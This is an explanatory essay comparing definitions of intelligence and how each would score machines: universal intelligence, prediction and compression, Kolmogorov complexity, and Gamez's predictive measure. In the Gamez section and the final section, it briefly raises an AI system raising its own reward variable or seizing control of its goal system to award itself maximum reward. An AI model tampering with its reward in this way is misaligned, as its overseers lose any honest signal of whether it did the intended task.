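# Acting well or predicting well: definitions of intelligence and how each would measure machines

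## What a definition of intelligence must settle before anything is measured

A definition of intelligence states what makes one person, animal or machine more intelligent than another. Psychologists have proposed such definitions for more than a century, mostly with people in mind, and artificial intelligence researchers have added others meant to fit machines as well. None has won general agreement. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, Edwin Boring as whatever intelligence tests measure, and the AI researcher Pei Wang as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

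Legg and Hutter found that most of the definitions involve an individual interacting with an environment, succeeding at some goal, and adapting to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their definition puts action first, while other researchers give priority to accurate prediction, the speed at which a system learns new skills, or its ability to cope when familiar rules stop working.

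These abilities tend to go together in people, so the choice of definition may not matter much in practice, but machines can have some of them without others. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

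Nobody can prove a definition correct. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced this problem with the word "probability". He proposed replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that is useful in science, then asking whether the replacement is satisfactory. He named four criteria for judging this, which Wang adapted to intelligence in 2019. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies them to six candidate definitions, from IQ scores to predictive ability.

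Carnap's first criterion is similarity. The new concept must serve in most of the cases where people used the old word, which rules out defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, even though that time can be measured precisely. Some departure is acceptable. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales and dolphins as fish and benefited from the change. The second criterion, exactness, requires rules of use that allow only one reading. Chen faults "complex problem solving" on this criterion because what counts as complex varies from one person to the next, and even more between people and machines. The third is fruitfulness. A concept is fruitful if it enters into many general laws, as temperature does, and Chen checks for this by asking whether researchers can afford to run the test and whether those who do better on it also do better in similar real situations.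 Simplicity ranks last, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that were otherwise about equal.

The criteria can conflict. Speed at solving 1,000 equations is a simple and exact measure, but it is far from what anyone means by intelligence. Chen requires that a definition not be badly deficient on any of the four criteria. This leaves much to judgement because there is no set rate for trading similarity against exactness, and two careful readers could well rank the same definitions differently.

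### Agents, environments and the Two Coins Game

Definitions of intelligence are easier to compare within a common framework, which Legg and Hutter take from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and a reward, a number that measures how good the agent's present situation is. The agent then acts again. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what has happened so far.

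Testers use rewards because they cannot explain the goal to every system. Experimenters cannot tell a rat what a maze is for, so they reward it with food. Legg and Hutter do the same for machines and acknowledge the drawback that a low score may mean that the agent could not do the task, or only that it never found out what the task was.

Their worked example is the Two Coins Game. In each cycle, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and the player guesses before they settle whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A right guess wins both coins, a reward of $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action and the fallen coins are the observation. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time and a guess of 0 or 2 wins a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 every time. If the coins are biased and each lands heads with probability *p*, one head has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*)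 and two heads have probability *p*², so 2 is the better guess once *p* exceeds two-thirds. A player who does not know *p* can count heads for a while and then switch if 2 seems to be the better guess.

In this game, predicting well and acting well coincide because the best guess is the most likely outcome. This depends on how the game is set up. The guess doesn't affect the coins, and every right guess pays the same. The player also sees how the coins land whatever the guess, so there is never a reason to guess badly to learn something. Suppose instead that a correct 2 paid $10. With fair coins, the player should now say 2, which brings in an average of $2.50 a round, compared with 50 cents for saying 1, even though one head is still the most likely result. The forecast is the same, but the player must now also weigh the payoffs to choose a guess. If the guess could also affect how the coins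 land, the player would need a separate forecast for each guess.

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, separates four steps. Induction builds a model from past data, prediction uses the model to forecast, decision picks the option with the best expected result, and action carries it out. In a passive environment, the agent's actions do not change what happens next, so the action step hardly matters. Taking an umbrella instead of sunglasses, for example, does not affect the weather. In an active environment, the future depends on what the agent does. A patient may die of the wrong treatment, and one bad move can lose a game of chess. Hutter considers the active case immensely harder to analyse. One reason is that a forecaster's mistake about today's weather does not affect tomorrow's, while a doctor who chooses the wrong treatment has to deal with its effects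 and never observes what the other treatment would have done.

An environment is passive if the agent's actions do not affect the course of events, even if they affect the reward. In the Two Coins Game, the reward depends on the agent's guess, but the guess does not affect how the coins land, so the environment is passive.

### Definitions and tests

A definition says what intelligence is, while a test is a procedure that someone can carry out. Legg and Hutter use randomness to explain why a definition should be kept separate from a test. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random when it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed, and it would be random by definition.

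Boring's definition is harder to defend for machines than for people. People's scores on different kinds of test question correlate, which is some reason to think that an IQ score reflects a general ability. But as Chen notes, researchers have built AI systems specifically to solve IQ-test problems, and a high score from one of those is weak evidence of ability at anything else. Legg and Hutter conclude that we should define intelligence as strongly and cleanly as possible and then look for better tests. But on Chen's reading of fruitfulness, one of the four criteria, a definition that nobody can test is deficient, however elegant it is.

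Most intelligence tests are static, meaning they ask fixed questions and score each answer separately. Legg and Hutter object that this measures what someone has already learned, so a quick learner with little schooling may score poorly. They prefer what psychologists call dynamic tests, in which the tester gives feedback after each attempt and sees how the person adapts. Such tests are expensive to run on people and open to the tester's bias, but a program can replace the tester when the subject is a machine.

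In an interactive test, each action also changes what the system faces next. The distinction between static and interactive tests overlaps only partly with the one between passive and active environments. A chess puzzle on paper, for example, is a static question about an active environment. The Two Coins Game rewards learning from feedback, which makes it dynamic in the psychologists' sense, but it is not interactive because no guess alters the next toss.

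### Kolmogorov complexity

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and expect the answer 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four places, and then 58. Legg and Hutter use this example to show that expecting 10 assumes a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor. Applying this principle to any machine in any environment requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the examiner's taste. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The universal computer that runs these programs is called the reference machine.

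A string of a trillion zeros is very long but has low complexity, because a short loop prints it and the number "one trillion" takes only about 40 bits to write down. For a string that begins 111010110000010 and continues just as irregularly, the shortest program more or less copies the string out. Most strings are like this because there are few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than *n*, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

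Changing the reference machine shifts the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. This shift is negligible for a patternless string of a trillion bits, but it may not be for very simple objects, and Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents under their measure can change with the reference machine.

A more serious problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Running all the programs up to a certain length and picking the shortest that prints the string doesn't work, because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can identify them. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives a formal proof, and *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a short version based on Berry's paradox.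 The paradox is that the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words" itself names that number in eleven words.

Suppose a 10,000-bit program could compute the complexity of any string. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. This second program needs the 10,000 bits of the first, about 20 bits to write "one million", and a little more for the search. So a program not much longer than 10,000 bits prints a string chosen because no program shorter than a million bits can print it, which is a contradiction. Making the original program longer does not help, because we can always raise the threshold, and writing down a threshold *m* takes only about log₂ *m* bits.

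One can approximate a string's Kolmogorov complexity from above by running every program up to slightly more than the string's own length for a limited time, noting the shortest that has printed the string, and then allowing more time. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has. File compressors also give an upper bound. When Vitányi uses them on natural data, he has to assume that the data contain nothing like the digits of π, which come from a short program that an ordinary compressor will not find. Turning a definition built on Kolmogorov complexity into a test therefore requires a computable substitute, and the scores will depend partly on the choice of substitute.

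### Where prediction and action part

Leaving technicalities aside, Legg and Hutter arrange four constructions in a table:

| | Universal agent | Universal test |
|---|---|---|
| Passive environment | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
| Active environment | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

Solomonoff induction is an ideal, incomputable predictor that weighs every computable explanation by its simplicity. The C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, is a set of letter-series problems of known complexity. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure, is an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. AIXI is the ideal, incomputable agent that maximises it. Legg and Hutter class universal intelligence as a definition, although the table lists it under "test". In 2007 they knew of no formal definition other than the C-Test that had produced a usable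 test.

If intelligence is accurate prediction, the upper row is enough, because a score for continuing sequences is a score for intelligence and what a system does with its forecasts is a separate matter. If intelligence is success at goals, the upper row is a special case. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* treats every passive problem, including classification, as a form of induction, but denies that game playing or optimisation can be reduced to induction. Legg and Hutter make a similar complaint about the C-Test, writing that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

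Scores for action, however, also reflect things that are not mental. Chen imagines an ordinary person controlling a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision. The person would do better on many kinds of problems with the robot than without it, even though their mind is the same. Chen still does not define intelligence as prediction alone, because that leaves unexplained how forecasts turn into benefits. His own proposal adds the ability to gain from forecasts. Hutter assumes that good decisions require predictions. Both sides therefore accept that intelligent action uses prediction, but they disagree about whether intelligence includes whatever else is needed to act well.

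### Four questions for every definition

Whether intelligence means acting well or predicting well, before a definition can yield a number it must specify which situations the system will face, what earns a score, how to combine the scores, and whether the knowledge and resources the system starts with count against it.

An IQ test samples a few kinds of puzzle that its makers thought important for people, while Legg and Hutter include every computable environment. The narrower the sample, the better a specialist like Deep Blue will look. Even a wide sample does not by itself settle how to compare the two agents in Chen's example, one superb at a single problem and the other merely good at many.

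A definition must also settle whether to score outcomes, which depend partly on luck. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He gives the player the note for every "Yes" and keeps it for every "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter therefore propose scoring expected success over many environments, where sound choices should bring better results on average.

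Averages need weights, and there is no obviously neutral set. Intelligence tests differ in how much weight they give to logic and language, depending on the culture and theories of the people who wrote them. Equal weights are mathematically impossible when there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, so the weights depend on the reference machine chosen to measure simplicity rather than on the examiner's taste.

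A definition must also settle how to account for the knowledge and computing power a system starts with. Two AI models may get the same IQ score even though only one had similar questions in its training data, and Chen doubts that anyone can easily tell from the outside, because the training sets are so large. Wang's definition includes limited computing resources, while Legg and Hutter leave them out, on the ground that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They do penalise slow learning, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime. They also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster and the adult makes fewer mistakes, so the answer depends on how much time the definition allows for learning and whether it adjusts for what the adult already knows.

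## Intelligence as prediction and compression

If intelligence is accurate prediction, a test needs only a source of data and a rule for scoring forecasts. The system assigns a probability to each possible next event, and the tester compares these probabilities with what happened. The tester doesn't have to choose a goal for the system or find a way to reward it.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual scoring rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability *p* that a forecaster gave to what then happened. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, it becomes a penalty in bits, −log₂ *p*. If it rains, a forecast of 80% rain gets a penalty of 0.32 bits and a forecast of 50% gets 1 bit. If it stays dry, the 80% forecast gets 2.32 bits, because it gave dry weather only a 20% chance. The penalty is infinite if the forecaster gave the true outcome a probability of zero.

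Under this rule, forecasters gain nothing by sounding more or less certain than they are. Suppose it rains on 80% of such days. A forecast of 80% then gets an average penalty of 0.72 bits a day, because 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72. A forecast of 95% reduces the penalty on wet days to 0.07 bits but raises it to 4.32 on dry ones, for an average of 0.92. A forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 1 bit every day. The average penalty is lowest when the forecast matches the true probability.

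The log losses on successive days add up to the log loss for the whole sequence, because the probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and logarithms turn products into sums.

### Why a better predictor is a better compressor

The loss is measured in bits because it is almost exactly the number of binary digits that arithmetic coding uses to store what happened. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the method in detail.

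Suppose one weather station wants to send another a record of three days, wet, wet and dry, and both use a forecast that gives an 80% chance of rain every day. The sender starts with the range from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower 80% to rain and the upper 20% to dry weather. The first day was wet, so the sender keeps 0 to 0.8. The second was also wet, so the sender keeps the lower 80% of that range, 0 to 0.64. The third was dry, so the sender keeps the upper 20% of what remains, 0.512 to 0.64. Any number in this final range identifies the sequence, and the sender picks the one with the fewest binary digits, 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. The receiver makes the same divisions. The number is below 0.8, so the first day was wet, below 0.64, so the second was wet, and above 0.512, so the third was dry.

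The final range has a width of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. Each halving of the width adds about one bit to the message, so the message needs about −log₂ 0.128 = 2.97 bits, which is the forecaster's total log loss for the three days. Rounding adds at most a couple of bits to the whole message, however long it is. Three days are too few for the forecasts to shorten the message, but for 1,000 days of which 800 were wet, this forecaster needs about 722 bits, compared with 1,000 for one who says 50% every day.

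The same procedure works on text if a language model supplies the probabilities. The model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text so far. Developers train language models to minimise the same sum of negative log probabilities, so ordinary training already teaches them to compress. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the size of the compressed text depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts the text.

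Conversely, you can turn a file compressor into a predictor by appending each candidate next letter to the file and measuring how much longer the compressed version gets. If an "e" adds 1 bit and a "q" adds 5, the compressor in effect gives "e" 2⁴, or 16, times the probability of "q".

### Solomonoff induction

None of this explains where a forecaster should get its probabilities. Ray Solomonoff's answer, in 1964, was to combine every predictor that anyone could write as a computer program. A predictor *q* whose program on the reference machine is ℓ(*q*) bits long starts with the weight 2^−ℓ(*q*), so each extra bit of length halves its weight. The combined probability of a sequence *x* is

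S(*x*) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*q*) · *q*(*x*),

where *q*(*x*) is the probability that predictor *q* gives to the sequence and the sum runs over all the programs.

Programs that predict well gain weight relative to the others as data come in. For example, a mixture might contain only two programs, with invented lengths of 5 and 10 bits. The 5-bit program assigns a 50% probability to heads on every toss of a coin, and the 10-bit program assigns 100%. They start with weights of 1/32 and 1/1,024, so the simpler program leads by 32 to 1. Each head halves the first program's weight, because it gave heads only 50%, and leaves the second's unchanged. The two are level after five heads, and after ten the second leads by 32 to 1. The mixture then gives heads a probability of about 98.5% on the next toss. A single tail would reduce the second program's weight to zero.

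The sense in which this is optimal follows from the formula. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so S(*x*) ≥ 2^−ℓ(*q*) · *q*(*x*) for every predictor *q*. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ S(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *q*(*x*) + ℓ(*q*).

The left side is the total number of bits the mixture needs to encode the sequence. It exceeds the number any computable predictor needs by at most the length of that predictor's program, no matter how long the sequence is. If the best program for some data is 1,000 bits long, the mixture needs at most 1,000 more bits than that program, or a thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols. The guarantee is strong only for long sequences, since a test of 50 symbols could end before the mixture has given most of its weight to the right program.

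The mixture is incomputable, like Kolmogorov complexity. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* also rules out a short, practical program that learns to predict anything, because the simplest predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity *n* has a complexity of roughly *n*.

### The Hutter Prize and the C-Test

In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of artificial intelligence. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge reads typed replies and decides whether they came from a person, so the result depends on the judge. Mahoney's test instead measures how far a program can compress a standard body of text. Predicting the next word takes grammar, facts about the world and sometimes reasoning. A program that knew how likely a person was to give each possible reply could also play the imitation game.

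The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter launched in 2006, now pays €5,000 for each 1% improvement on the record for compressing enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia from March 2006. Entrants must reproduce the file exactly, and the size of the decompression program counts towards the total. The rules allow one processor core, about 10 gigabytes of memory and roughly 50 hours of running time. In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the file to about 110.8 million bytes, or 11% of its original size.

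Counting the decompression program stops entrants from hiding the text inside it. It also rules out large language models, as results from Delétang and colleagues show. They compressed a billion bytes each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Their compressors included the general-purpose program gzip, the image format PNG, a small language model they trained only on Wikipedia, and Llama 2, a Meta model with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

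| | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the program or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| Small Wikipedia model | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |

Llama 2 compresses the text to a smaller file than the prize record does, but its parameters take up 14 times as much space as the original text. Whether that should count against it depends on what the test is for. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the parameters because a model can compress any amount of text, so their size becomes negligible by comparison. That is reasonable for a model in everyday use, but a test that ignores size gives full credit for whatever the model memorised beforehand.

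The C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, replaces the large file with short letter series, which the person or program taking the test has to continue. The series a, d, g, j, … has a complexity rating of 9, and the next letter is m. A harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …, has a rating of 12. It interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, so the next letter is g. A formula determines the ratings, so nobody has to try the questions on people first to find out which are hard.

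Kolmogorov complexity can't be used for the ratings because it isn't computable in general. As *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, Hernández-Orallo instead uses Kt, a computable substitute devised by Leonid Levin. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 30. A very short program therefore doesn't count as a simple explanation if it takes an enormous time to run. The search for the best program can also stop, because a program that has already run for too long can't have the lowest score.

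Data can have a pattern even when a compressor scores poorly on them. One file in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) came from a linear congruential generator, which makes random-looking numbers by repeatedly multiplying by one constant, adding another and keeping a remainder. The researchers identified the generator, and its constants are enough to encode the file very compactly. A compressor that looks only for repeated strings or common letters would miss the rule.

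### Do better compressors do better on other tests?

Mahoney's proposal is useful only if programs that compress well are also good at other things. Llama 2's results are some evidence of this, since it compressed images better than PNG. Delétang and colleagues got similar results with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, but it reduced speech recordings to 16.4% of their size, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The small Wikipedia model had learned something much narrower and more than doubled the size of the images.

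Huang and colleagues tested the link directly on 31 publicly available language models. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, then compared this with its average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would put every model on a falling straight line. A model's benchmark score was typically within about three percentage points of the score predicted from its compression.

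The relation was much weaker when the text didn't match the task, for example when the researchers compared compression of code with scores on general knowledge. They also left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics, because these had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training. The three generally scored higher than their compression predicted. This supports using compression as a measure, since it probably estimated their ability more accurately than the benchmarks did.

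A correlation like this could arise simply because more parameters and more training data tend to improve both compression and benchmark scores. The two may not move together when someone changes a model in another way, and later work has found several cases in which they don't.

The most common case is post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Information Capacity* (2025) compares models before and after post-training and finds that it makes them more useful but worse at predicting plain text, with larger losses in the latest models. Huang and colleagues studied only raw models, for much the same reason. A compression test would therefore tend to rank a raw model above the assistant made from it, although most people would call the assistant more capable.

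Engineers who shrink models to save memory see a similar gap. They often check the shrunken model by its perplexity, which is the average log loss expressed as the number of equally likely options the model is effectively choosing between. *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026) reports that two shrinking methods differed by only 0.30 in perplexity but differed substantially on reasoning tests. Liu and Huang (2026), in *SemanticFold*, altered a small Qwen model so that it merged some of its internal states. The model became better at predicting a fixed set of continuations, but its accuracy on reasoning problems fell by 5.2 percentage points. The margin of error runs from 0.6 to 9.8 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and the result comes from one small model.

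Even among unaltered models, the relation between compression and ability may not always be linear. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) covers a wider range of programming languages and tasks and finds a logarithmic relation, so equal savings in bits do not bring equal gains in ability. Compression could still rank models correctly, but the difference between two models' bit counts would not directly measure the difference in their ability.

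Many AI systems now use tools, which a score for the model alone leaves out. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) measures how many bits a whole system saves when it can use its surroundings. Recording chess took 9.8 bits a move as plain text, but 6.5 when the system could consult a program that identifies the legal moves. This score covers the model and its tools together, and it reflects how well they reconstruct a game somebody else played, which is a different task from choosing a good move.

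### Choice of text, memorisation and noise

Every compression test depends on the choice of data. No compressor can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Huang and colleagues suggest matching the text to the ability of interest, and found that a mixture of code and mathematics papers worked better than either alone for problems that need both. Matching the text helps to predict benchmark scores. But someone still has to judge which abilities matter, as the maker of an IQ test does, and compression was supposed to avoid that judgment.

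Memorisation is a particular concern with large models, because their training data may include the test. A model that has stored a text can predict it almost perfectly without being able to predict anything else. Testers usually guard against this by using text that people wrote after the model's training ended. They need little of it, since Huang and colleagues found that about three million characters were enough for a stable result. Memorising may also make a model worse at predicting new data. *Know Your Limits* (2025) offers a proof that this happens when a model is trained to beat the entropy of its training data, which is the average loss that even a perfect predictor would have.

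New text still consists largely of old facts and familiar phrases. Questions about future events are a stricter check because nobody has written the answers down yet. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks people and language models for the probabilities of these events and scores them once the results are known. It uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. An 80% forecast of something that happens scores 0.04, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Live forecasting is slow because each question yields one outcome, sometimes after months, while a page of text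 provides thousands of characters to predict at once.

Another objection is that a log score treats all bits alike. Suppose one system predicts the grain in a photograph slightly better than its rivals and saves a tenth of a bit on each of a million pixels. A second system alone foresees that a bridge will collapse, which saves it ten bits. The first system wins by almost 100,000 bits. Kolmogorov complexity has a related flaw. *Predictability, complexity and learning* points out that it is closer to what people mean by randomness than to what they mean by complexity.

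Pure noise doesn't change how good predictors rank. No predictor can average less than 1 bit per toss on a fair coin, so coin tosses add the same amount to every good predictor's total. The photograph's grain can still affect the ranking, because it is partly predictable but useless. A tester could give the bridge more weight, but would first have to decide what the forecasts are for.

### Prediction as the core of intelligence

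Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that prediction is the brain's main activity. In Jakob Hohwy's 2013 version, called predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors. Gamez (2021) describes how this might work in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Each layer of the brain predicts the activity of the layer below, compares the predictions it receives with its own activity and passes the errors back up. This would explain why the brain has more connections running down than up. Gamez concedes that there is little evidence for such theories, although they fit what we know about the brain.

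The theory also covers action. Someone who expects to be holding a cup but isn't can remove the error by revising the expectation or by picking up the cup. A standard objection is that an animal could then avoid surprises by staying in a dark room.

Tjøstheim and Stephens, whose work Chen reviews, argue from evolution that intelligence is accurate prediction. An animal's nerves and muscles take time to respond, so a lion chasing an antelope has to aim for where the antelope will be. More accurate predictions help an animal eat and avoid being eaten. On their view, general intelligence is the ability to carry accurate predictions over to new contexts. In a 2016 study by Audet and colleagues, finches from towns were better than country finches at solving problems and at dropping a learned rule when the rewards changed. By this definition, both groups are intelligent, but the town birds have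 more general intelligence.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, goes further in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, arguing that prediction is fundamental to life as well as to brains. He cites language models, which acquired a wide range of abilities by learning to predict the next word. Their success is good evidence that training a system to predict can make it intelligent, but weaker evidence that its prediction score measures its intelligence, because post-training improves models while making that score worse.

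Chen rates the prediction definition highly because it is simple and because it is easy to check whether a forecast came true. He finds it weakest on similarity to the everyday concept of intelligence, since it would count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent. The definition also explains how someone knows they will be late but not why they start walking faster. Chen proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis to fill this gap.

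### Gamez's measure of predictive intelligence

Gamez turns the idea into a formula meant to work for people, animals and machines. He gives several reasons for not basing it on goals or rewards. Drinking beer and watching Netflix are rewarding but have little to do with intelligence, and clever people often choose goals they are unlikely to reach. In a computer, "reward" is only a label on a variable, and the system might increase that variable directly. An agent in a world that switches randomly between 0 and 1 could adopt every possible pattern as a goal and achieve one of them by doing nothing. If two agents work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres and only one is strong enough to do it, the strong one gets a higher intelligence score on a reward-based measure.

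The objection about random patterns works only if agents choose their own goals, but in Legg and Hutter's framework the environment supplies the reward. The objection about the rock is harder to answer, and Chen's example of the person with the robot illustrates the same point.

His measure, P, compares an agent's predictions with what its own sensors and other internal states later do. Gamez uses internal states because agents perceive different worlds. It would be unfair to test a person on smells that only a dog can detect. For each prediction he calculates the Hellinger distance between the predicted probabilities *pᵢ* and the actual ones *qᵢ*:

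H = (1/√2) · √Σ(√*pᵢ* − √*qᵢ*)².

This is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, so 1 − H measures accuracy. If rain has a true probability of 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 1 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.77. The agent's predictive intelligence in one environment is

PI = (K/L) · Σ(1 − H),

where the sum covers every state of the environment that the agent can tell apart, every internal state and every time it makes predictions about. L is the length of the predictions and K their length after compression, which stands in for Kolmogorov complexity. The ratio K/L gives less credit for simple, repetitive predictions. An agent that correctly says "50%" for a fair coin a million times matches the true probabilities perfectly, but its predictions compress to almost nothing, so it earns little. This deals with pure noise more directly than the log score does.

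To combine environments, Gamez adds up the PI values and multiplies the total by a factor, which is the complexity of all the environments together divided by the sum of their separate complexities. Two nearly identical mazes have a joint complexity about equal to that of one maze, so the factor is about one half and the agent gets no credit for the repetition. For two very different environments, the factor is close to 1. He calls the result crystallised intelligence, borrowing the psychologists' term for stored ability, and defines fluid intelligence as the rate at which crystallised intelligence changes. Oddly, this means that an agent that has learned everything about its surroundings has no fluid intelligence, however quickly it learned.

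Gamez tried the measure on a simulated agent in a set of mazes. The agent could turn or jump forward, and it had sensors for the square it was on and the squares in front and to either side. It predicted what its sensors would show after each move, giving every possibility an equal chance when it had no experience. To find the true probabilities, the program switched off the agent's learning and made it try every move from every position. The program then switched learning back on and tracked both kinds of intelligence as the agent explored. Gamez (2025), in *P*, reports two experiments with a later version of the measure, one on an agent in a virtual maze and one on an agent that predicted time-series data (measurements ordered by time).

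These experiments show that a computer can calculate P for small systems. Gamez hopes to put people, animals and AIs on one scale, but that would require evidence that the scores agree with some other sign of intelligence. The method will also be hard to extend because the Hellinger distance, unlike the log score, requires the true probabilities and not only the outcome, and nobody can rerun a stock market from every position to find them.

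Gamez acknowledges that random guessing earns some credit, as the 50% forecast of rain did, and suggests subtracting a random guesser's score. He also acknowledges that a system could fill its memory with counters that go up by one at every step and predict them perfectly. Each counter would add little to the score, but there could be a great many of them, and they would work in every environment. He proposes weighting internal states by how strongly they depend on the environment, which requires someone to decide which states of the environment to compare them with. For a brain or a computer, the tester must also decide which physical states count as predictions.

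## Universal intelligence: success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition into a formula for universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ).

Υ is the Greek capital upsilon, π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V represents the "ability to achieve goals" in the informal definition, and the sum represents the "wide range of environments". The weight 2^−K(μ) has no counterpart in the informal definition. It comes from Occam's razor and largely determines which agents score well.

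### The informal definition

The definition first appeared in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005). The 2007 paper supports it with ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, such as W. F. Dearborn's "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Legg and Hutter chose these ten because they express a similar view, so their agreement is only weak evidence of a wider consensus.

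A statement signed by 52 experts defines intelligence by listing abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter's informal definition leaves these out, because the abilities an agent needs depend on its tasks, and a machine might succeed with abilities that people lack. They treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, so their formula scores only what an agent achieves.

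### The value of a policy in one environment

Every reward lies between 0 and 1. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 when the agent observes "warm", 0.3 for "hot" and 0 for "cold". The agent's policy can involve chance, and anything that turns a history into an action counts as an agent, including a person pressing keys.

Adding up rewards that arrive at different times is less straightforward. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

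Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by some factor below 1 for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 when it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 when it is 100 cycles away, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject any fixed horizon for a universal measure because some task will always need a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

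They instead admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy is then simply

V(π, μ) = E(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where *r*₁ is the reward in cycle 1 and E means the average over everything that might happen. Each environment now sets its own timetable. One might pay 1 for a win after a million moves and nothing before that. Another might offer up to 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second and so on, in which case an agent that needs ten cycles to work out what to do can earn at most about a thousandth of the total afterwards.

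The real universe doesn't seem to have any such limit on rewards. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe itself doesn't assign rewards. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot. The most accurate framework would therefore have a separate goal system that interprets the world and rewards the agent, and the limit would apply to that system. They make the goal system part of the environment for simplicity. Giving the agent control of it would make the framework meaningless, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward.

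### Which environments count, and for how much

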